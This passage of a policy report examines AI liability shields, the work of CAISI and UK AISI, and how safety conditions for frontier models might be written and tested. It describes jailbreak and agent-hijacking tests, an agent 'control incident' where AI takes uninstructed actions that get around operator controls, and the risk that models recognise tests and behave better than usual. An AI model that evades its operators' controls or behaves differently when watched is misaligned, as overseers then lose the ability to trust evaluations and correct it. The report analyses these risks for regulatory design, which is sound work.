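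UK AISI also tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found that the two performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, a narrower gap than it had measured through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate of four months falls within this range. The two bodies have an agreement to share research and testing, so their results may not be fully independent. Their agreement is still encouraging, because a court would have had little use for either result if the two had differed widely on the same model.

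CAISI finished its report 22 days after the model came out. The June executive order envisages developers giving the government up to 30 days with a new model, so a review of this depth would fit within that time unless several developers submitted models in the same month.

A regulator would have to judge whether a model's safeguards hold, as well as how capable the model is. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, and tried to hijack software agents running on it. According to NIST (2026), the model looked more robust than other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone who runs it on their own computer can remove the safeguards.

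Both bodies depend on developers for access to closed models. DSIT reports that UK AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than thirty of the most advanced models. CAISI has agreements with all five leading American companies, so the two bodies differ less in access than in budget.

### Whether anyone acted on CAISI's findings

The export controls on Mythos and Fable were a chance for CAISI to influence a major decision. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then the center's director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the Transformer article describes the decision to block the models as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listens to, including former AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent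 and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed the Commerce Department to restore access.

Political leaders have overruled their technical staff before. The Atomic Energy Commission approved the Fermi reactor despite its advisers' doubts, but those doubts at least became public. Nobody outside the government can compare the decision on Mythos with what CAISI's testers found. The controls may have been far too strict or lifted far too early.

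Under a liability bargain, if officials approved a model against CAISI's advice and the model then caused a disaster, the developer would keep its liability shield. The victims might never learn that the government's own experts had objected.

### CAISI's independence in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in the spring and summer of 2026. The White House removed one of them, the respected former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April, four days into the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

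There is a reasonable case against letting a developer's former employee run the agency that tests that developer's models. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same problem when it borrowed the head of its hazards work from Monsanto. But many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned it at the companies that build them, and an agency can keep a new director out of decisions about a former employer. Christiano came from OpenAI and still had his job in July. If the objection was to Anthropic in particular, the White House was choosing which company's former staff may regulate the industry.

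Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman took over (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November, when the head of NIST, its parent institute, was also serving as its acting director.

The administration also restricted what the public could learn from the center. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June the administration told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

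The halt was only partial. NIST published the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and, six days later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which included a test of how well the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Both reports were about Chinese models, whereas in late 2024 CAISI and UK AISI had published joint tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The administration seems to have been willing to publicize its testers' findings on Chinese models but not on American ones. A liability bargain would need the reports on American models, since their developers would hold the liability shield.

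The testers could leave out details that would help criminals and still publish their conclusions, as they did for Kimi K3. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The White House has been just as reluctant to explain its own testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office agreed in September to settle a public records lawsuit and then declined to produce key documents.

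The US AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more attention to the potential of commercial AI, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On September 29, 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the US Department of Commerce explains on its website. The center's name was changed again to match.

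NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the government. The center is supposed to test models for demonstrable risks, such as hacking and chemical weapons, and help companies write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensure American dominance of international standards. These duties give the center some of the conflict the Atomic Energy Commission once had between promoting an industry and judging it.

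In the autumn, the White House set up an informal reporting arrangement with the center, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously to protect current staff. Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

Other people think, with some reason, that the arrangement could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. CAISI had little influence over the Mythos decision when it was buried inside a standards institute. An adviser who can reach the president's staff may do more good than one who publishes reports that nobody reads. Moving CAISI closer to the president could well help if the aim is for him to hear about a dangerous model before its release.

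Under a liability bargain, however, the same staff's findings would help decide whether a developer kept protection worth billions of dollars, so the developer would have a strong reason to lobby the White House about those findings. More money would not solve this, especially as the administration that provided it could take it away. The testers would need some protection from the people they report to, such as a director with a fixed term or a legal duty to publish, neither of which CAISI has.

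### Why people listen to UK AISI

UK AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI does, but developers seem to benefit more from its tests. In September 2025 OpenAI credited both with finding problems in its products. CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, that an attacker could have combined to take control of that computer. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. UK AISI had sent more than a dozen reports of ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

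By mid-2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic had released Mythos and Fable, and each company had published a document describing the tests behind its release. Both documents list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. CAISI may have found some too, because companies choose what to include and American officials may have wanted its results kept private. But UK AISI had far more people to look for flaws.

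These findings help explain why companies cooperate. A developer gets a skilled team to attack its model for free before criminals do, and can fix the problems before launch. The UK government (2025) says that the institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body and already helps companies in this way. The arrangement works best when the company wants to know about a flaw and can fix it cheaply. It would be much weaker if the testers concluded that a model was too dangerous to release at all, since the company would stand to lose billions of dollars by heeding them.

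UK AISI's other advantage is its place in the British government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and gives its results to existing regulators. Leung, the institute's technology chief, also advises the prime minister on AI. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until this year, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency.

On November 29, 2026, the institute's current directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and called for a new national conversation about AI, according to the transcript in Liam Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He read out their warning that companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence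 that this was speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham's office published the whole letter that afternoon.

The British institute is also close to the head of government, which has increased its influence. The main difference from CAISI is that the public can read the institute's letter to the prime minister, so a prime minister who ignored it would at least have to explain why.

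This openness depends on the government's goodwill. UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, and ministers could replace its leaders or stop its publications, much as the Trump administration did with CAISI. They have already changed its mission once, in 2025, when they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, welcomed the new name as a sign of a more focused remit.

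Britain also wants help from the companies that UK AISI tests, and a government that relies on a developer's gifts will find it harder to block that developer's next model. The October funding package includes a new laboratory for detecting biological threats, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in free use of their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and this kind of cooperation may save lives.

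### Institutes in other countries

Several other governments have set up institutes with mainly scientific and advisory mandates. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, develops testing methods and guidance. In October 2026 it published an evaluation that found the Chinese model GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). South Korea's institute belongs to a state electronics research laboratory. A law in force since January 2026 gives it a statutory basis, which CAISI lacks, but leaves enforcement to the science ministry. Canada's institute funds and conducts safety research with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, compared with about US$10 million a year for CAISI. Singapore's institute is a research center at Nanyang Technological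 University that works on testing and safe deployment. India's is a network of universities and other partners that emphasizes tools and risks specific to the country. None of the five institutes licenses frontier models, although Japan's tests could help a small regulator elsewhere check its own results.

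## Whether safety conditions for frontier AI can be written and tested

A developer under a liability bargain has to know before it releases a model whether it qualifies for the liability shield. If the model later causes harm, a court has to decide whether the developer met the safety conditions. Skilled testers can help with both, but only after someone has written down what counts as passing.

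### The parts of an enforceable condition

An enforceable safety condition needs a defined harm and a measure that rises or falls with it. It also needs a threshold at which the developer fails and a prescribed test method, so that two inspectors get the same result. Because every test has some error, the condition must also state who bears the risk when a result is doubtful.

The Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 reactor cooling rule had nearly all of this. The harm to prevent was a melted core, the measure was the temperature of the metal around the fuel, the threshold was 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, and the agency prescribed how to calculate the temperature.

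Methods for testing AI are much less settled. In early 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were only beginning to emerge. NIST has also noted that some developers and testers publish benchmark results without error bars and that many evaluations lack a human baseline for comparison. In July, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union finished their first joint guidance on evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

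The table sets out one attempt at a condition for each of two dangers. The thresholds are placeholders.

| Part | Help with biological weapons | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The model enables an untrained person to make a dangerous virus | An AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's controls |
| Measure | Novices' success rate at harmless but similar laboratory work with the model, divided by their success rate with only the internet | Share of test tasks in which this happens |
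| Threshold | 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Test method | Randomized trial in a real laboratory | Outside testers run the model on realistic tasks in a sealed-off network |
| Doubtful results | The developer fails unless the whole 95% confidence interval is below 2 | The developer fails unless the whole 95% confidence interval is below 1 in 10,000 |

### Help with biological weapons

The first measure, which researchers call uplift, is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. The US government is still working out how to measure it. NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) that it had published a first public draft on the subject on November 24, 2026, and wanted comments by February 22. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's term for AI.) Such guidance can standardize a test method, but Congress or an agency would still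 have to choose the threshold.

The largest published trial gives an idea of what the condition would require. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

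The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were mainly tested on growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, a series of tasks that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers taught participants laboratory safety and how to use AI models, but no biology.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group managed to grow cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

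Under the condition in the table, these models would have failed, even though fewer people succeeded with them than without them. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but with only nine successes in total, the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If the regulator instead had to prove danger, and could block a model only when the whole interval was above 2, the same models would have passed easily, so the outcome depends on how the rule treats uncertain results.

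A bigger trial would narrow the interval. If a model made no difference and 6.6% of each group succeeded, a trial would need roughly 900 people to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is below 2. An easier task would produce more successes, but a limit of 2 could then be impossible to exceed. In the internet group, 55.3% managed to grow cells, so even a model that made every user succeed at that task would reach a ratio of only 1.8.

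The threshold is also hard to justify because nobody knows the baseline risk. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance that somebody starts an epidemic adds far less risk than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance. Novices may be the wrong people to test, because a trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. A model that does little for students might do much more for an expert. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

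### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Even a perfect trial would have trouble keeping up with new models. The researchers changed the models available to participants during this one, adding OpenAI's new GPT-5 six weeks in and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper is dated February 2026, almost eight months after the first session, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

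The laboratory work alone took nearly twice the 30 days of pre-release government access that the June executive order envisaged. A developer that releases a new model every three months would probably have replaced the model before the results were ready.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, are much faster. CAISI completed its whole assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry and the first from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But the models in the Boston trial did little to help novices in the laboratory, even though they had done very well on biology benchmarks, in some cases better than experts.

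An agency could use benchmarks to clear weak models and save the trials for strong ones. That would spare small developers a lot of trouble, but frontier models would still need trials. The agency could also run one trial for each generation of models and apply the result to later versions until benchmark scores rose by a fixed amount. This is probably the best available compromise, but when a model improved sharply, the agency would have to rely on old results unless it could delay the release while it ran a new trial.

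### Loss of human control

The harm in the second condition comes from an official definition. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight imposed by their operator. An action doesn't count if a hacker or the operator told the agent to take it.

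That definition is a good start, but an inspector would have trouble applying it. It covers "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones, so a developer could argue that the agent broke no rule anyone had thought of. It also leaves open which actions are significant. The agencies wrote it to help companies manage incidents voluntarily. A loose definition does little harm there, but the looseness would matter a great deal if billions of dollars depended on whether an incident had occurred.

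Software can run thousands of tests at once, but someone has to check the records for incidents. If a model completes n tasks without an incident, its true incident rate is probably no higher than about 3/n, so 30,000 tasks without an incident would satisfy the condition in the table. In practice, another AI model would read most of those records, and NIST still lists when to rely on AI judges as an open question.

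The threshold would have to reflect how much the model is used and how severe the incidents are. A model that does a million tasks a day could meet a limit of one incident per 10,000 tasks and still have 100 incidents a day. Most of them might be trivial, but one could be catastrophic.

The statistics also assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Unlike a reactor part, a model may recognize a test and behave better than usual. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic listed among the limitations of its analysis that its models might notice evaluations more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes. If so, more testing of the same kind would only make the agency more confident in a wrong answer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models are harder to oversee.

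Rules about a developer's conduct are easier to check. The October guidance recommends that companies monitor agents for unexpected activity, keep the evidence, make sure containment works before restarting an agent, and notify the government. An inspector can find out whether a company did each of these things, but a company could do all of them and still lose control of a model.

### A threshold inside Anthropic

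A condition that applies at release can also come too late, because a developer may already be using the model to build the next one. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic measuring the speed-up.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, which METR did not test itself.

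Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's composite of many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

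Suppose a safety condition took effect once a company's progress had doubled in speed. Even with far better access than an outside tester normally gets, METR could not have told a court with confidence whether Anthropic had reached that threshold. Its tests are also becoming less informative, because models already score near the top of many benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

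Readers cannot check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up progress could increase the danger. But Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Secrecy from competitors cannot fully explain that, since METR could have seen the figures without publishing them.

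METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one understated how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup was substantial but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

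The public statement was not false, and Anthropic did think its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a company near a threshold has a strong incentive to describe a doubtful result as a pass. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

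A regulator could fix part of this by demanding the private figures by law and keeping them confidential, as the FDA does with manufacturing secrets. The staffing needed isn't prohibitive, either. METR's eleven weeks came to about half a person-year. Repeating the exercise four times a year at five developers would take ten or eleven people, about a third of CAISI's estimated technical staff, but would answer only one of the many questions a regulator has to ask.

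### Making the developer argue that the model is safe

If an agency cannot write a good general test, it can ask the developer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular model is acceptably safe for a given use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that developers should eventually have to submit one before a large training run, much as companies do to build and operate nuclear plants. The safety case would cover the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it. The regulator could block the training run if it was not convinced.

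This approach handles doubtful results simply, by requiring the developer to resolve the doubt. It also lets the argument change with the technology, so legislators do not have to amend a law whenever a benchmark becomes too easy.

Anthropic's August report is already close to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally and has escaped the company's notice is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained these models, and direct tests of them. Anthropic concludes from each line only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

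A regulator would have to judge how much the four lines add to one another. If four checks each miss three in ten dangerous models, and they fail for unrelated reasons, fewer than one dangerous model in a hundred gets past all four. If they all miss the same models, such as those that behave well whenever they recognize a test, three in ten get through. A regulator who can confirm only that the developer ran four checks cannot tell which is the case.

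Reviewing a safety case also requires patiently checking tedious details. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too crude, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

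METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. An agency in the same position could refuse the license, which would penalize the developer of a safe model for a weak argument, or grant it on evidence the developer had never supplied. The agency would probably be right to refuse until the developer improved the argument, provided the review took days rather than months.

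Reviewers also need to see the raw evidence. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Experts who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they have little chance of discovering that a measurement is wrong.

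The hardest skill is noticing a danger the developer left out. Edward Teller's reactor committee did this in the 1950s by trying to think of a worse accident than the designers had considered. Few people can do the same for a frontier model, and most of them work for the companies that would write the safety cases.

### Licensing before there is a standard

One objection to licensing frontier models is that an agency would have no agreed safety standard to apply. Supporters can answer that the Atomic Energy Commission also lacked one for reactors, and licensed them case by case for years before it adopted general design criteria.

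This answer is sound but limited. An agency can refuse a particular design for a particular reason without having a rule that fits every design. It can also learn from early decisions what the rules should be. If five AI developers each released four models a year, the agency would make twenty decisions a year, so it could gain experience much faster than the nuclear regulators did. But it would have to publish its reasons for anyone else to learn from them.

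But the reactor precedent is less encouraging in practice. The Fermi reactor took about seven years to get from application to startup, which gave its reviewers time to learn, and it stayed in one place once built. The AEC could also draw on experiments at its own laboratories and require a strong containment building or a remote site to guard against accidents nobody had foreseen. An AI agency would have weeks to review a model, and it would have no safeguard as reliable as a containment building once millions of people were using that model. Even with its advantages, the AEC approved the Fermi permit over its advisers' doubts, and a vague standard made that easier.

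The nuclear precedent is weakest on liability protection. A reactor owner kept the liability cap even after breaking the safety rules, so courts could apply the cap without deciding what the rules required. A better bargain would remove the protection from an AI developer that broke its safety conditions. Courts would then have to decide whether the developer had met those conditions, and "reasonable assurance" of safety would be far too vague a standard for that.

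An agency could make safety conditions enforceable without agreement on a general standard by turning the promises in each safety case into terms of the license. If the developer's argument relies on monitoring every AI agent inside the company, the license would require that monitoring and specify how to test it. A court could then check whether the developer had kept its promise, much as it can compare a vaccine with the license for making it. These terms might still be insufficient, because a developer could keep every promise and be wrong about its model. The liability shield would then protect it from claims by the people it had harmed.

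## AI liability shields on offer and who would check their conditions

A court could check a developer's promises if they were written into a license, but an agency would have to issue that license. American legislators have drafted two liability shields for AI developers, and neither would have an agency issue licenses. Illinois's SB 3444 would protect developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. The federal RISE Act would protect them from lawsuits over mistakes their products make in professional work, such as medicine or law. Neither bill has become law.

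Neither bill assigns anyone to check its conditions in advance, unlike the policy analyst Dean Ball's certification proposal and California's SB 813, which rely on private certifiers. Two older federal laws protect the makers of medical devices and anti-terrorism products, but only after a federal office has examined the product.

| Law or bill | Protection | Condition | Who checks it first | Result of a breach |
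|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (Illinois bill) | No liability for the largest disasters | Publish a safety protocol and a report, or have a protocol and sign an access agreement | Nobody | Possible loss of the shield, but no stated fine |
| RISE Act (federal bill) | No liability for errors in professional use | Publish documents about the model and keep them current | Nobody | Loss of the shield, though a late update matters only if it caused the harm |
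| Medical Device Amendments (1976) | No liability under most state-law claims over an approved device | Get the device approved and build it as approved | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Lawsuits based on the violation, and possible loss of approval |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | A cap on damages after a terrorist attack | Show that the product works, and carry insurance | Department of Homeland Security | Loss of protection after a change that could make the product significantly worse |

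### Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would exempt a developer that met its conditions from liability for "critical harms" unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

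A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or "materially" enables. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If a gang directed a model step by step in an attack on the power grid, the shield would not apply, and the victims could sue the developer under ordinary law.

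The threshold gives developers a strange incentive, because they could owe less for a deadlier accident. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a developer whose AI agent acted on its own and killed 99 people could owe $990 million, but it would owe nothing if the agent killed 100. Under the nuclear cap, by contrast, reactor owners pay for an accident up to the limit and are protected only above it.

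To qualify for the shield, a developer has to publish two documents. The first is a safety and security protocol, which summarizes at a high level how the developer tests its models, which results it would consider concerning and how it responds to them. The second, due when the model is released, is a report summarizing the test results and the steps taken to address any risks. The developer sets its own danger thresholds and may redact trade secrets and "proprietary information" from both documents.

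The developer must also have followed its protocol, but only "prior to the release" of the model. If the developer runs the model itself, the protocol must describe how it will monitor for critical harm after release. But a developer that stopped monitoring the day after launch would still be protected.

A developer can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way, and no official has to agree with that judgment.

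The bill also treats a developer that has produced a similar safety protocol as compliant if it takes either of two steps. It can agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Or it can sign an agreement with a federal agency that gives the agency access to the developer's models for research, facilitates evaluations of them, and allows the government to publish information about evaluations of released models.

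This shortcut is loosely drafted. The ordinary route requires the developer to have followed its protocol before release, but the shortcut requires only that it "produced" one. The clause then treats the developer as having complied with the whole subsection, including the exclusion for reckless conduct. A court would probably not excuse a reckless developer on that basis, because the shortcut was hardly meant to replace the requirement not to be reckless, but a defense lawyer would certainly make the argument.

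A developer using the federal shortcut must certify to the attorney general that it has signed a suitable agreement. A false certificate violates the act, but the bill sets no penalty for it and doesn't state that the developer loses its shield.

### A disaster covered by the bill

Suppose a developer signs an agreement giving CAISI access to its models, files the certificate, publishes its protocol and report, and releases a new model. A year later, a small group uses the model to make a virus that kills 300 people, and the victims' families sue in Illinois.

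The deaths count as a critical harm because there are more than 100 and a biological weapon caused them. The developer has its agreement, so the families can win only by proving that it acted intentionally or recklessly. If they can't, they get nothing from the developer, and the bill creates no fund to pay them instead.

In this case, no one outside the company needs to have judged the model safe. The developer decided what counted as dangerous and whether its model met that definition. The attorney general received a certificate about a contract. CAISI could have tested the model, but the bill doesn't require it to, and its staff may have been busy with another company's release. Even if CAISI did test the model, it had no power to approve or reject it. The court has to decide only whether the developer was reckless, and a model can be very dangerous even if no one was reckless.

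If a developer released a model after CAISI had warned it about biological weapons, the warning could help the families show that the developer was reckless, but they would have to obtain it first. The bill requires only that the agreement *allow* the government to publish its findings, and the Trump administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on leading models. The developer also has an incentive to sign the agreement but undergo very little testing, because signing helps it qualify for the shield, while each test might produce evidence that takes the shield away.

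The recklessness exclusion could still help, because a developer that ignored an obvious danger might lose the shield. The company in the earlier example would buy the $50 million safety measure if skipping it carried more than a one-in-four chance of being found reckless after an accident.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that it would be very hard to prove a developer had acted intentionally when AI was involved. Recklessness is easier to prove, but usually still requires showing that the company knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. Lior also noted that the law normally holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind.

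### OpenAI's position in April and in June

OpenAI endorsed Illinois bill SB 3444 in April 2026, according to a Wired report cited in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). A spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require safety and child protection plans and make developers liable for some harms to children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has helped legislators write bills that would increase developers' liability, told Munis that SB 3444 offered nearly total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

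By contrast, OpenAI's legislative plan of June 2, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), included liability, with no blanket safe harbors, among the ways to hold developers accountable, according to the newsletter summary in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

This is not quite a reversal. SB 3444 has conditions and covers only certain disasters, so OpenAI could say it was never a blanket safe harbor. But OpenAI has had a testing agreement with CAISI since 2024, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. If either document satisfies the bill, OpenAI could have obtained the shield without doing anything new for safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the plan, points out that OpenAI offered only a principle on liability and left others to turn it into a workable standard.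 Until someone does, it is hard to say which shields OpenAI would now reject.

Illinois has since adopted a different bill, SB 315, as its frontier model law. Even if SB 3444 had passed, its protection might not have lasted, because it would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Illinois also could not have stopped victims from suing in other states under those states' laws.

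### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act, *S. 2081*, in the U.S. Senate in June 2025. The bill would give AI developers immunity from civil lawsuits over errors their products make while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using them to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to meet the bill's disclosure rules and not have acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. The immunity would override state law, except for claims such as fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

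Before deploying the product, the developer would have to publish a model card describing the training data, tests, known limitations and safeguards. It would also have to publish the model specification, which VentureBeat (2025) describes as the full system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behavior. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals clearly how the product can fail.

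These conditions are much better than Illinois's. A lawyer can easily check whether a model card was on a website on a particular day. Professionals could also use what they read, which makes disclosure a safety measure in itself. Similarly, drug law usually requires a manufacturer to warn the doctor rather than the patient.

Checking the quality of the documents is harder. The bill requires a model card to be consistent with industry standards and at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. If every company tests its products badly, a bad test may satisfy the bill. No agency would review the card, so the first official to review it might be a judge, after someone had been hurt.

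A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way for the product to fail. Suppose a company learns on March 5 that its product sometimes recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and doesn't update the documents. A patient harmed by the error on March 20 cannot sue the company unless it was reckless. A patient harmed on April 10 can sue, but must show that the missing update caused the injury, which will be difficult if the doctor never read the model card.

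Under the RISE Act, doctors would remain liable for malpractice, so a doctor who accepted an obviously absurd dose would have to pay. But if the error was subtle and the doctor took reasonable care, neither the doctor nor the developer would owe the patient anything. Unlike the vaccine act, which created a compensation program for people in a similar position, the RISE Act would not create one for these patients.

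Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, advised Lummis's office on the bill and tentatively endorsed it. According to VentureBeat, he was concerned that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, that thirty days could be too long in a crisis, and that companies might redact too much. The first problem limits what the bill could achieve, because a company with something alarming to hide would have the most reason to decline the shield.

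Lummis presented the bill as a fair exchange in which developers are open about their products and professionals use their own judgment. This exchange is reasonable for ordinary mistakes, where a trained person, usually insured, stands between the model and the victim. It wouldn't work for an engineered virus, because nobody between the model and the victims would be trying to prevent the harm.

### What the FDA had to do before courts barred lawsuits

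The Supreme Court has ruled twice on how much federal review is enough to block a lawsuit over a medical device. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. Manufacturers argued that a damages award was such a requirement, so patients could not sue over a device the FDA had allowed on the market.

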